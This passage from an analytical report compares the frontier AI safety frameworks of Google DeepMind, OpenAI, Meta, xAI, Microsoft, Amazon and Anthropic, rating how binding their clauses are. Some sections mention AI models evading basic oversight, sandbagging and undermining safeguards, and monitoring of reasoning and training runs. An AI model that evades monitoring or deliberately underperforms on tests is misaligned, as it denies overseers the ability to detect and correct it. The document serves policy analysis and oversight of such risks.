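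In their most demanding promise, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The required act is as definite as the one in Anthropic's pause rule. The condition is much less definite, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk stays below them. A company that sets a high threshold restricts itself very little. The clause is therefore a decision right, though a doubtful case, because a company could turn it into a binding rule by writing an exact threshold into its own framework.

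The remaining promises are mostly weaker. Signatories will "continually invest" in their ability to do all this, which is an aspiration. They will be open with the public about how they carry out the pledge, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". This is a decision right, because each company judges whether the exception applies. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. This is a binding rule, but a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

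The Seoul pledge also lets signatories change their approaches, but commits them to disclosing any change, "including their reasons, through public updates". Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their frameworks since, and this clause is useful for judging those revisions.

### Google DeepMind's first version

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for capability thresholds. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then determines the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The first thresholds covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. "Early warning evaluations" would flag a model before it reached a threshold.

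Google was "aiming to evaluate" its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The compute interval was longer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and the word "aiming" made the schedule an aspiration. If a model reached the thresholds in the warning tests, Google would write a response plan. This rule was binding, but it only required Google to have a plan. The clause on putting a model on hold allowed Google to add protocols instead, so it could comply without stopping anything.

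Some of the technical detail was concrete. Google described five levels of security, from ordinary corporate practice to hardware on which the model's weights are generally inaccessible to any human. At the third deployment level, it would release a model only after testing showed that its safeguards met a set target. However, Google had not yet decided which level each threshold called for, so a reader could not tell what protection a dangerous model would need. It also did not name anyone who would decide. It called the framework "exploratory" and aimed to put it into operation by early 2025.

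### From named councils to a "governance function"

Google DeepMind (2025) published Version 2.0 on February 4, 2025, shortly before the French summit. It recommended a security level for each misuse threshold, using a RAND scale that ranks protection by the strength of the attackers it should withstand. It also introduced the framework's first real restriction on releases. A model past a misuse threshold could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, assessable argument that the risks are acceptably low. Google named three bodies that might review its response plans: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council. The wording, which included "such as" and "and/or", left open which of them would act.

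Two other clauses became vaguer. Google replaced the testing interval with "We intend to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly". If safeguards were insufficient, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Unlike the first version, this one described a hold that would last until adequate safeguards existed, but the hold was optional.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September 2025, removes the sentence about a hold and replaces the three councils with an "appropriate governance function" that reviews the safety case. Google never publicly invoked the hold before removing it, so the closest of the six outcomes is "rewritten before it applied".

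The same version extended the gate from general release to every external deployment of a model past a threshold. For models past the thresholds on AI research, the gate also covered large-scale use inside Google. The company committed to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model, which made a binding rule of what had been only an intention. That assessment is tied to release, whereas the 2024 interval would have prompted tests as a model grew.

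METR credited Version 3.0 with conditions for halting development as well as deployment, but there is little basis for the claim about development. Google accepts the risk of further development if it considers the security of the weights adequate. This implies that poor security could be a reason to stop, but Google doesn't say that it would stop. It explicitly does not require deployment safeguards for further development.

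| Clause | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aiming" for every 6x in effective compute | "Intend" to test regularly | Assessment for the first external deployment | The same, with an exception for low-risk deployments |
| Safeguards not ready | Hold, or additional protocols | Plan "may involve" a hold | No hold clause | No hold clause |
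| Who decides | Nobody named | Corporate bodies, with three councils as examples | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Speed-up that marks the first AI research threshold | For example, 3x | For example, 2x | No figure | No figure |

### Thresholds without numbers

The last row of the table shows a loss of precision that matters for enforcement. In Version 2.0, a model reached the first AI research threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 drops both the figure and the word "can", so a model that could accelerate progress but has not yet been used to do so falls outside the definition. Google also removed the figure from the cyberattack threshold, which was a reduction in an attacker's costs of "an order of magnitude or more" and is now "sufficient uplift" to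 cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The new weapons threshold is broader in one respect, because it covers attackers with medium as well as low resources. But it is harder to hold the company to a definition without a figure. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components of the work were becoming automated. Under the 2025 wording, readers could have asked whether the acceleration was above or below twofold, but now they have to ask whether "significant" in the report means the same as "substantially" in the framework.

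### Google's competitor clause

Google's framework lets the behavior of other developers affect Google's own safeguards, and Google widened this provision in September 2025. Version 2.0 allowed lower security for a model not meaningfully more capable than other widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 dropped that condition and instead uses a comparison with public models "that have weaker security applied".

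Google also considers other companies' models when deciding whether to release its own. It reasons that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023. Google judges whether a model has reached a threshold by comparison with a world without generative AI, so rivals' models don't affect that judgment and can only reduce what Google has to do afterward.

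The argument for the clause is sensible. A terrorist who can get the same help from an unguarded model gains little from a weakness in Google's, so strict safeguards would burden Google's users without protecting many people. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. It does not promise to announce when it has relied on the clause, so outsiders might never learn that it had lowered its safeguards because of a competitor's conduct.

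The dependence is greatest at the highest threshold, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost. Google writes that the theft of such a model "could be catastrophic". It recommends RAND's fourth security level for it and adds that the whole field must adopt this level.

### What changed in April 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind lists it as the fourth version, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest more than five months later. The company's change log lists six changes, two of which strengthen the framework most.

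Google raised the recommended security for models that cross its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds. The new level, 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches one goes through a similar process of assessment and mitigation, in proportion to the smaller harm.

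One of these tracked levels covers models that can work out details of their own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" them significantly undermining human control. Google's commitments on this risk weakened, then grew stronger. In Version 2.0, it considered automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning an effective mitigation. In Version 3.0, such monitoring was "one possible mitigation" in a section labeled "illustrative only". Under Version 3.1, Google will carry out periodic assessments once a model reaches this level, and will add further safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them. The duty to assess is a binding rule, although "periodic" sets no interval, and the duty to add safeguards is a decision right. Google also moved this ability from its critical levels to the lower tier in Version 3.1 and dropped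 the next stage, which covered models whose attempts to undermine control would go undetected even if their outputs were monitored.

Other edits loosened the framework. Google may now skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. When a model sets off an early alert but Google judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. Google also replaced Version 3.0's promise of an update at least once a year with a promise of a review in Version 3.1.

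One small change, however, made the framework stricter. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which made them illustrations, while version 3.1 uses only "if". The conditions still involve so many judgments that they remain decision rights. Google can consider a model's security adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or accept the risk because it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh it.

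*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a GovAI staff member, describes the update as a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. Its main criticism about decision-making is that the new governance section is thin. Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The February 2025 version at least named three councils. Under the current text, Google would breach the release gate only if it deployed a model past a threshold without any determination, and an outsider would not know who should have made one.

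Judging by the frameworks alone, Google has only partly met the Seoul pledge's requirement to explain revisions. In the change log, Google attributes the higher security level to the threat from insiders and non-state attackers. But it gives no reason in Version 3.0 or Version 3.1 for removing the hold clause or the names of the councils, and Version 3.0 lists its predecessors only by date.

### Meta

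Meta's first framework had the most explicit stopping clause of this group. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a critical-risk model that "cannot be mitigated". The thresholds weakened that promise because they depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that offered the same dangerous help as a rival's would arguably not uniquely enable anything, so the definition could work as a competitor clause without mentioning competitors. A leadership team decided whether to approve a model, ask for more safeguards or order further tests.

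Meta tied the scope of that framework to the Seoul pledge and applied it to its forthcoming most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates Version 1.1 to July 14, 2025. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, a risk the earlier document did not include.

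Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous" and presents it as part of making safety work keep pace with more capable models. Meta released a safety report on its model Muse Spark at the same time. Adding a category of risk broadens a framework's coverage but doesn't make the clauses within each category firmer, so it supports only part of the claim that the framework is "more rigorous".

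### xAI

xAI (2025) began with a draft that could not constrain anything it was then building. The February 2025 text applied to "future models not currently in development", and xAI planned an updated version within three months. That version is dated August 20. It covers models such as Grok, which made it a considerable improvement, since existing products could now fall short of it.

The August version also contains unusually exact numbers. One criterion for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Another was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders could check these figures far more easily than Google's "acceptable level" of risk. They could also see that the second limit is lenient, because a model that lied in 49 percent of the test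 cases would pass.

It is less clear whether xAI bound itself to these figures. xAI (2025) introduces its thresholds only as ones it "may utilize", so they count as aspirations, though firmer wording would have made them binding rules.

Regulation seems to have prompted the next revision. At the end of December, xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and wrote that it "complies with" the California law about to take effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses frameworks against 65 criteria, observes that legislation increasingly uses these documents as a reference. By June 2026, xAI (2026) was also using terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It now sorts model behavior into abuse potential (such as weakness against jailbreaks), "concerning propensities" (such as deceiving users)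 and dual-use abilities (such as hacking).

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Its 2025 framework provides for pausing development and deployment if the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The word "sufficiently" makes this a decision right, as it does at OpenAI. Microsoft is more specific than OpenAI about who decides. The executive officers in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment.

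Microsoft also openly explains that it avoids exact limits because qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while the science of assessing these risks is young, in a passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The science is indeed young, but without exact limits, two reviewers could rate a model differently based on the same test results, with neither clearly wrong.

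Amazon's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses a critical threshold and the existing safeguards are inadequate, Amazon will not deploy it until it has added appropriate ones, and senior leadership reviews the decision. The framework has no corresponding clause on development, which is a substantial gap for automated AI research because much of the danger would come from the company's own use of a model before release.

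For each company, the table lists the most demanding clause, who has the final say, and the weakest wording on a severe risk. The clauses for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon come from their 2025 frameworks, which Meta and xAI have since revised.

| Company | Strongest rule | Final decision-maker | Weakest statement on a severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment (binding rule, with an exception for low-risk deployments) | "Appropriate governance function" | Security for a model that automates AI research is a recommendation to the whole field |
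| Meta | Stop developing a critical-risk model that "cannot be mitigated" (decision right, doubtful) | A leadership team | Thresholds count only what a model would "uniquely enable" |
| xAI | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (aspiration, doubtful) | The company, through its own assessment | Thresholds and procedures it "may utilize" |
| Microsoft | Pause if a risk cannot be sufficiently mitigated (decision right) | Executive officers or their delegates | Qualitative thresholds, chosen for "flexibility" |
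| Amazon | Withhold a model past a critical threshold until it has appropriate safeguards (decision right) | Senior leadership | No condition for halting development |

Of the five companies' strongest rules, only Google's counts as binding, and it requires a test. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, none of the five has adopted an unambiguous rule that stops a model at a written limit.

### Smaller signatories and Chinese developers

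Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focuses its framework on harms its customers might face now, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA bases a model's risk category on its abilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts. The harms it covers include unlawful discrimination at scale as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Neither framework sets a point at which the company would refuse to release a catastrophically dangerous model, partly because catastrophe is not the main subject of either.

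Magic, a startup that builds coding models, made a narrower but firmer promise to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models. This is a binding rule because deploying such a model before the tests existed would breach it. G42 sets thresholds for biological and cyber threats that call for "strict, proactive measures", a phrase that lets the company choose the measures. Naver's framework has no capability thresholds, but it covers loss of control, which G42's does not.

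METR's December 2025 list of twelve published frameworks covers ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the sixteen, is not on it. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison includes Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It names a framework for each of the five Western developers in the comparison but none for the three Chinese ones. Of those three, only Zhipu was an original signatory and had therefore promised, like Google and Meta, to publish a framework.

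## April 2025: OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI replaced its beta framework on April 15, 2025, about sixteen months after publishing it. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a clearer clause on halting development, but it drops the written limit on which models OpenAI could release. OpenAI now relies on its own judgment of whether its safeguards are good enough.

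### Two thresholds in three areas

Version 2 covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests its models in three "Tracked Categories", each with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented one.

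| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal |
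| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

The last definition is the most exact. Someone with OpenAI's records could tell from the dates whether a jump like the one from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, had taken only four weeks. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the acceleration would have lasted several months before the company had to recognize it. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, has no numerical threshold.

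Version 2 sets a higher Critical threshold for weapons than the beta did. A model that could help anyone make a known weapon was Critical under the beta but would only be High under Version 2.

OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, have preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can follow up with "deep dives", such as laboratory studies. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

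### What OpenAI dropped, and why

OpenAI says it revised the framework because stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, more frequent releases required tests that could keep up, more companies were building frontier models, and the field had learned from experience. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

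Persuasion did not meet these criteria. OpenAI argued that many of the dangers of persuasion need a society-wide response and don't fit the company's definition of severe harm. In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other means, including its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

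Mowshowitz, who had liked parts of the beta, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive to me" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to the beta's critical threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for what its models could do in 2025, but much weaker for the model the beta described, which could presumably cause severe harm.

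OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "Research Categories", partly because the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. It also split up the beta's model autonomy category, making self-improvement a tracked category and making self-replication and acting independently over long periods research categories. It added two more research categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). OpenAI's promises to study all of these and share summaries "where feasible" are mostly aspirations.

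The most important thing OpenAI removed was the post-mitigation score, which came from repeating the dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI calls this approach "flawed". The criticism is sound, because a model that refuses every test question scores low even if an attacker could easily get around its refusals. But the beta framework's limit on releases had depended on this score, and OpenAI did not replace that limit with another fixed one.

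| Subject | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at a post-mitigation score of medium or below (binding rule) | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (decision right) |
| Further development | Only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" of safety (decision right, doubtful) | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards (binding rule, with some doubt) |
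| Tests before release | Required for the post-mitigation score (binding rule) | Automated tests for every covered model (binding rule) |
| Tests during development | At every doubling of effective compute (binding rule) | At a chosen point, if forecasts justify it (decision right) |
| Outside review | Audits at intervals set by the advisory group (decision right) | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and "when available and feasible" (decision right) |

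### What must be in place

When a model reaches High in the biological or cyber category, OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet the company's High standard, and must have safeguards against misuse before offering it to outsiders. Before large-scale use of a High cyber model inside the company, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself takes harmful actions. A model that reaches High for self-improvement requires only the security controls. This gap is surprising because such a model would be most useful, and perhaps most dangerous, inside OpenAI.

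OpenAI said in its announcement that it was introducing "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. The framework has more detail than the beta on what might count as evidence, such as how often expert testers get past the safeguards or how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. But OpenAI calls its lists of such evidence illustrative and sets no level that a safeguard has to reach.

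In 2023, Stein-Perlman had expected to be happy with the finished framework, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he called the new text "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment. He thought the structure made more sense and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. His main objection, which is correct for the clause on releases, was that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

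The clause on Critical models is stricter. In all three categories, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Halting is a definite act, the thresholds have written definitions, and someone with the company's records could check whether a standard existed. The clause therefore counts as a binding rule, though its placement in a column of safeguard "guidelines" leaves some doubt.

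The halt requirement is also easy to satisfy. As worded, the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. A separate clause requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but OpenAI again judges whether they do. Version 2 lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. It also doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, so an internal document could end the halt.

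### A release decision, step by step

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new frontier model.

1. Staff run the automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deep dive first.
3. If the model needs new safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains.
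4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests what to change. It "will strive" to keep its suggestions targeted and non-disruptive.
5. Leadership, which still means the chief executive or his delegate, approves or rejects the recommendation. Leadership may also accept whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can ask for reports. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

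Leadership still appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chief executive thus chooses his own advisers and can replace them fairly quickly. Version 2 no longer mentions consulting the board on these appointments. Under the beta, the board received the documentation automatically, but its committee now gets "visibility into processes" and may have to ask for the rest.

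The framework explicitly allows leadership to act without the advisory group, repeating the beta's statement that the group cannot "filibuster". The decision stands unless the board reverses it, and leadership has no separate duty to tell the board that it bypassed the group. The holder of a decision right can usually breach it by skipping a required step, but leadership can bypass the group without a breach because the framework doesn't require it to hear the group's advice.

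Employees might still notice, because they can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations, but the chief executive deciding alone would not be one, because the framework permits it.

Changes to the framework go through the same process, so leadership can approve an amendment against the group's advice. A binding rule also requires OpenAI to review the framework at least once a year. The company can comply without changing or publishing anything, so outsiders can't check whether a review took place by April 2026.

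Version 2 also doesn't name the preparedness team, which the beta had given the job of running the tests and proposing scores, so OpenAI could disband the team without breaching any clause. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had done so the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### The competitor clause

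The beta's main limits did not depend on what other companies did. Version 2 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI sets several conditions:

- It must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Outsiders could see a rival's release, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are comparable.
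- It must assess that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is also OpenAI's judgment, and it becomes easier to make the more dangerous the rival already is.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change. This is a binding rule, because a secret adjustment would breach it.
- It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to show this. Sharing the information is a binding rule, although OpenAI chooses what to share. The comparison itself is a matter of judgment.

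The permission as a whole is a decision right. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep very few and still comply.

Other companies' texts from the same period are mostly looser. Anthropic's original exception covered only an extreme emergency. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

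| Text | What a rival must have done | What the company may do | Duty to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scaled so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions | Make its case "to the extent possible" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Passed or nearly passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, and press the US government to regulate |
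| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Made a similarly capable model widely available without demonstrable severe harm | Use lower security | None |
| Meta, 2025 | Offered the same dangerous help | Arguably treat the threshold as not reached | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Acknowledge the change and share evidence |
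| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Released a similarly capable model with weaker security | Use lower security | None |

OpenAI's clause is the only one in the table that requires the company to stay stricter than its rival. It and Anthropic's footnote are among the few that would leave a clear public record.

OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause. It would have had to announce doing so, and none of its main statements on Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, mentions the clause. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI defended the release by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, without comparing them to a competitor's.

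However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what the public knows about their safeguards. The conditions above do not apply to this routine step. If a rival's careless release led the group to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, OpenAI could argue that it had not adjusted its requirements and so had nothing to announce. The absence of an announcement is therefore only moderate evidence that competition has not affected OpenAI's safeguards.

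### Can a framework demand anything?

The most systematic criticism of Version 2 is *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, September 2025). The paper uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for the people who use it. Its scale runs from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand", with "discourage" and "refuse" for actions that an object hinders or prevents. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe constraints that nobody can work around. For example, a sign asking visitors to sign in is a request, while a locked door refuses entry.

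They first compared the risks in the framework with a list of 24 categories compiled from the research literature. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories, requests some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. They then used the scale to rate passages about leadership, the advisory group and the board committee. They concluded that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk, guarantees no mitigation and lets the chief executive release even more dangerous models.

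One of their reasons is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which would be true of every company's framework, however strict its wording. By this reasoning, a promise to publish a report every six months would be only a request, and so would a statute, since people can disobey that too. If no document can reach the top of the scale, a score below the top doesn't distinguish OpenAI from other companies.

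Coggins and colleagues also apply this reason inconsistently. They find that the framework "refuses" to let the advisory group block leadership's decisions, although they treat both refusing and demanding as something nobody can work around. If the framework can't be said to "demand" a safety test because it is only a document, the same reason rules out saying that it "refuses" the group a veto.

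Their other reason is much better because it is based on the framework's text. The chief executive appoints the advisers, decides what resources they get and may reject or bypass their advice. A framework that required the board's consent for a release would do better on this point. The argument supports their conclusion about safeguards before release, where OpenAI sets the standard and its chief executive can accept the remaining risk.

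Coggins and colleagues are less convincing about testing. They infer from the filibuster sentence that the chief executive may skip the tests, but that sentence only lets him decide without the advisory group. It doesn't permit him to release an untested model. OpenAI writes that before deployment "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", and covered models include every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company. Releasing one untested would be a recognizable breach, so the duty to test is a binding rule, though OpenAI chooses the tests.

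The paper also doesn't classify the instruction to halt development, the one most likely to count as a demand. OpenAI treats the clauses on Critical models as obligations. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" and reports that the company paused work that did not yet comply with its new safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI read its own text as more than a "request", though it doesn't show that the safeguards were good enough.

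Two smaller findings also need qualification. The first, that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities, is based on the removal of the words "low" and "medium" from the framework. The beta already permitted such releases, so "allows" would be more accurate. The second is that the chief executive co-leads the board committee meant to oversee him. That would be a serious conflict of interest, but the evidence is a May 2024 announcement that may have been out of date when the paper appeared.

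Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one company's framework. Applying the same scale to several would show whether it distinguishes strict frameworks from lenient ones. Their title is correct in the narrow sense that no voluntary document can guarantee a company will do what it promises, but a rule can be binding without guaranteeing that the company obeys it.

### The missing third version

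In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It confirmed that Astra had reached that level on September 1, in a post that still linked to the April 2025 framework, and released the model two days later.

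The clause was worded as an expectation, so OpenAI did not breach it. But an update would have been the natural place to set the Critical standard that Version 2 leaves out. In August the company paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. The halt clause may have required more, depending partly on whether OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard internally, which outsiders can't check.

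Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on legal requirements, in which it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

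The stated plans are aspirations. In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to combine its safeguards across training and deployment, and that it intends to involve outside organizations. The same post contains one much firmer requirement, that OpenAI monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity".

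The monitoring requirement is worded like a binding rule, while "expected to" makes the pause less certain. Both appear in a blog post rather than the framework, so OpenAI could drop them without consulting its advisory group. Adding the monitoring requirement to the framework's next version would at least restore a fixed rule on checking models during training, which OpenAI lost when it removed the beta's testing interval.

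## May 2025: Anthropic's stricter safeguards take effect

Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on October 15, 2024, almost thirteen months after publishing it. In version 2.0, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced", and most of the flexibility was in how it would decide whether a model needed stronger protection.

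Under version 1.0, Anthropic chose its tests in advance and the board approved them. Version 2.0 instead requires staff to make a case that a model is far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the change also removed the pass marks that someone with the company's records could have checked the results against.

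The clearest example is the 2023 autonomy threshold, which no longer triggers ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, a model at that level only prompts further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that such abilities did not warrant ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. A model reaches it if it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it can accelerate scaling so much that effective compute grows as much in one year as it did in an average two-year period since 2018. Anthropic estimated that this would be roughly a thousandfold increase.

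Version 2.0 also added two binding rules. Anthropic must notify the US government when a model needs more than the ASL-2 protections, and about once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether the company's decisions were good.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

In its review of the first year, published alongside the new version, Anthropic listed four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk.

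| What version 1.0 asked for | What Anthropic did | Outcome | What version 2.0 asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished a round three days late | Kept late | Tests every six months |
| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without updating the policy | Kept (doubtful) | A case based on tests that staff choose |
| Nearly the best available methods of drawing out a model's abilities | Left basic methods out of some tests | Kept in part | Methods that match what realistic attackers could do |
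| A sixfold safety margin, as an aim | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish it | Goal missed | Informal forecasts of how test results will improve |

Replacing the autonomy tasks was hardly a failure, since Anthropic had written in 2023 that they would "almost certainly change substantially" and thought the new ones were a better test. The only doubt is whether Anthropic also had to amend its policy, which it considered ambiguous on this point.

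The weak methods matter more because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Some tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or taking the best of several attempts. A determined attacker would try both. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities, and it began tracking such gaps.

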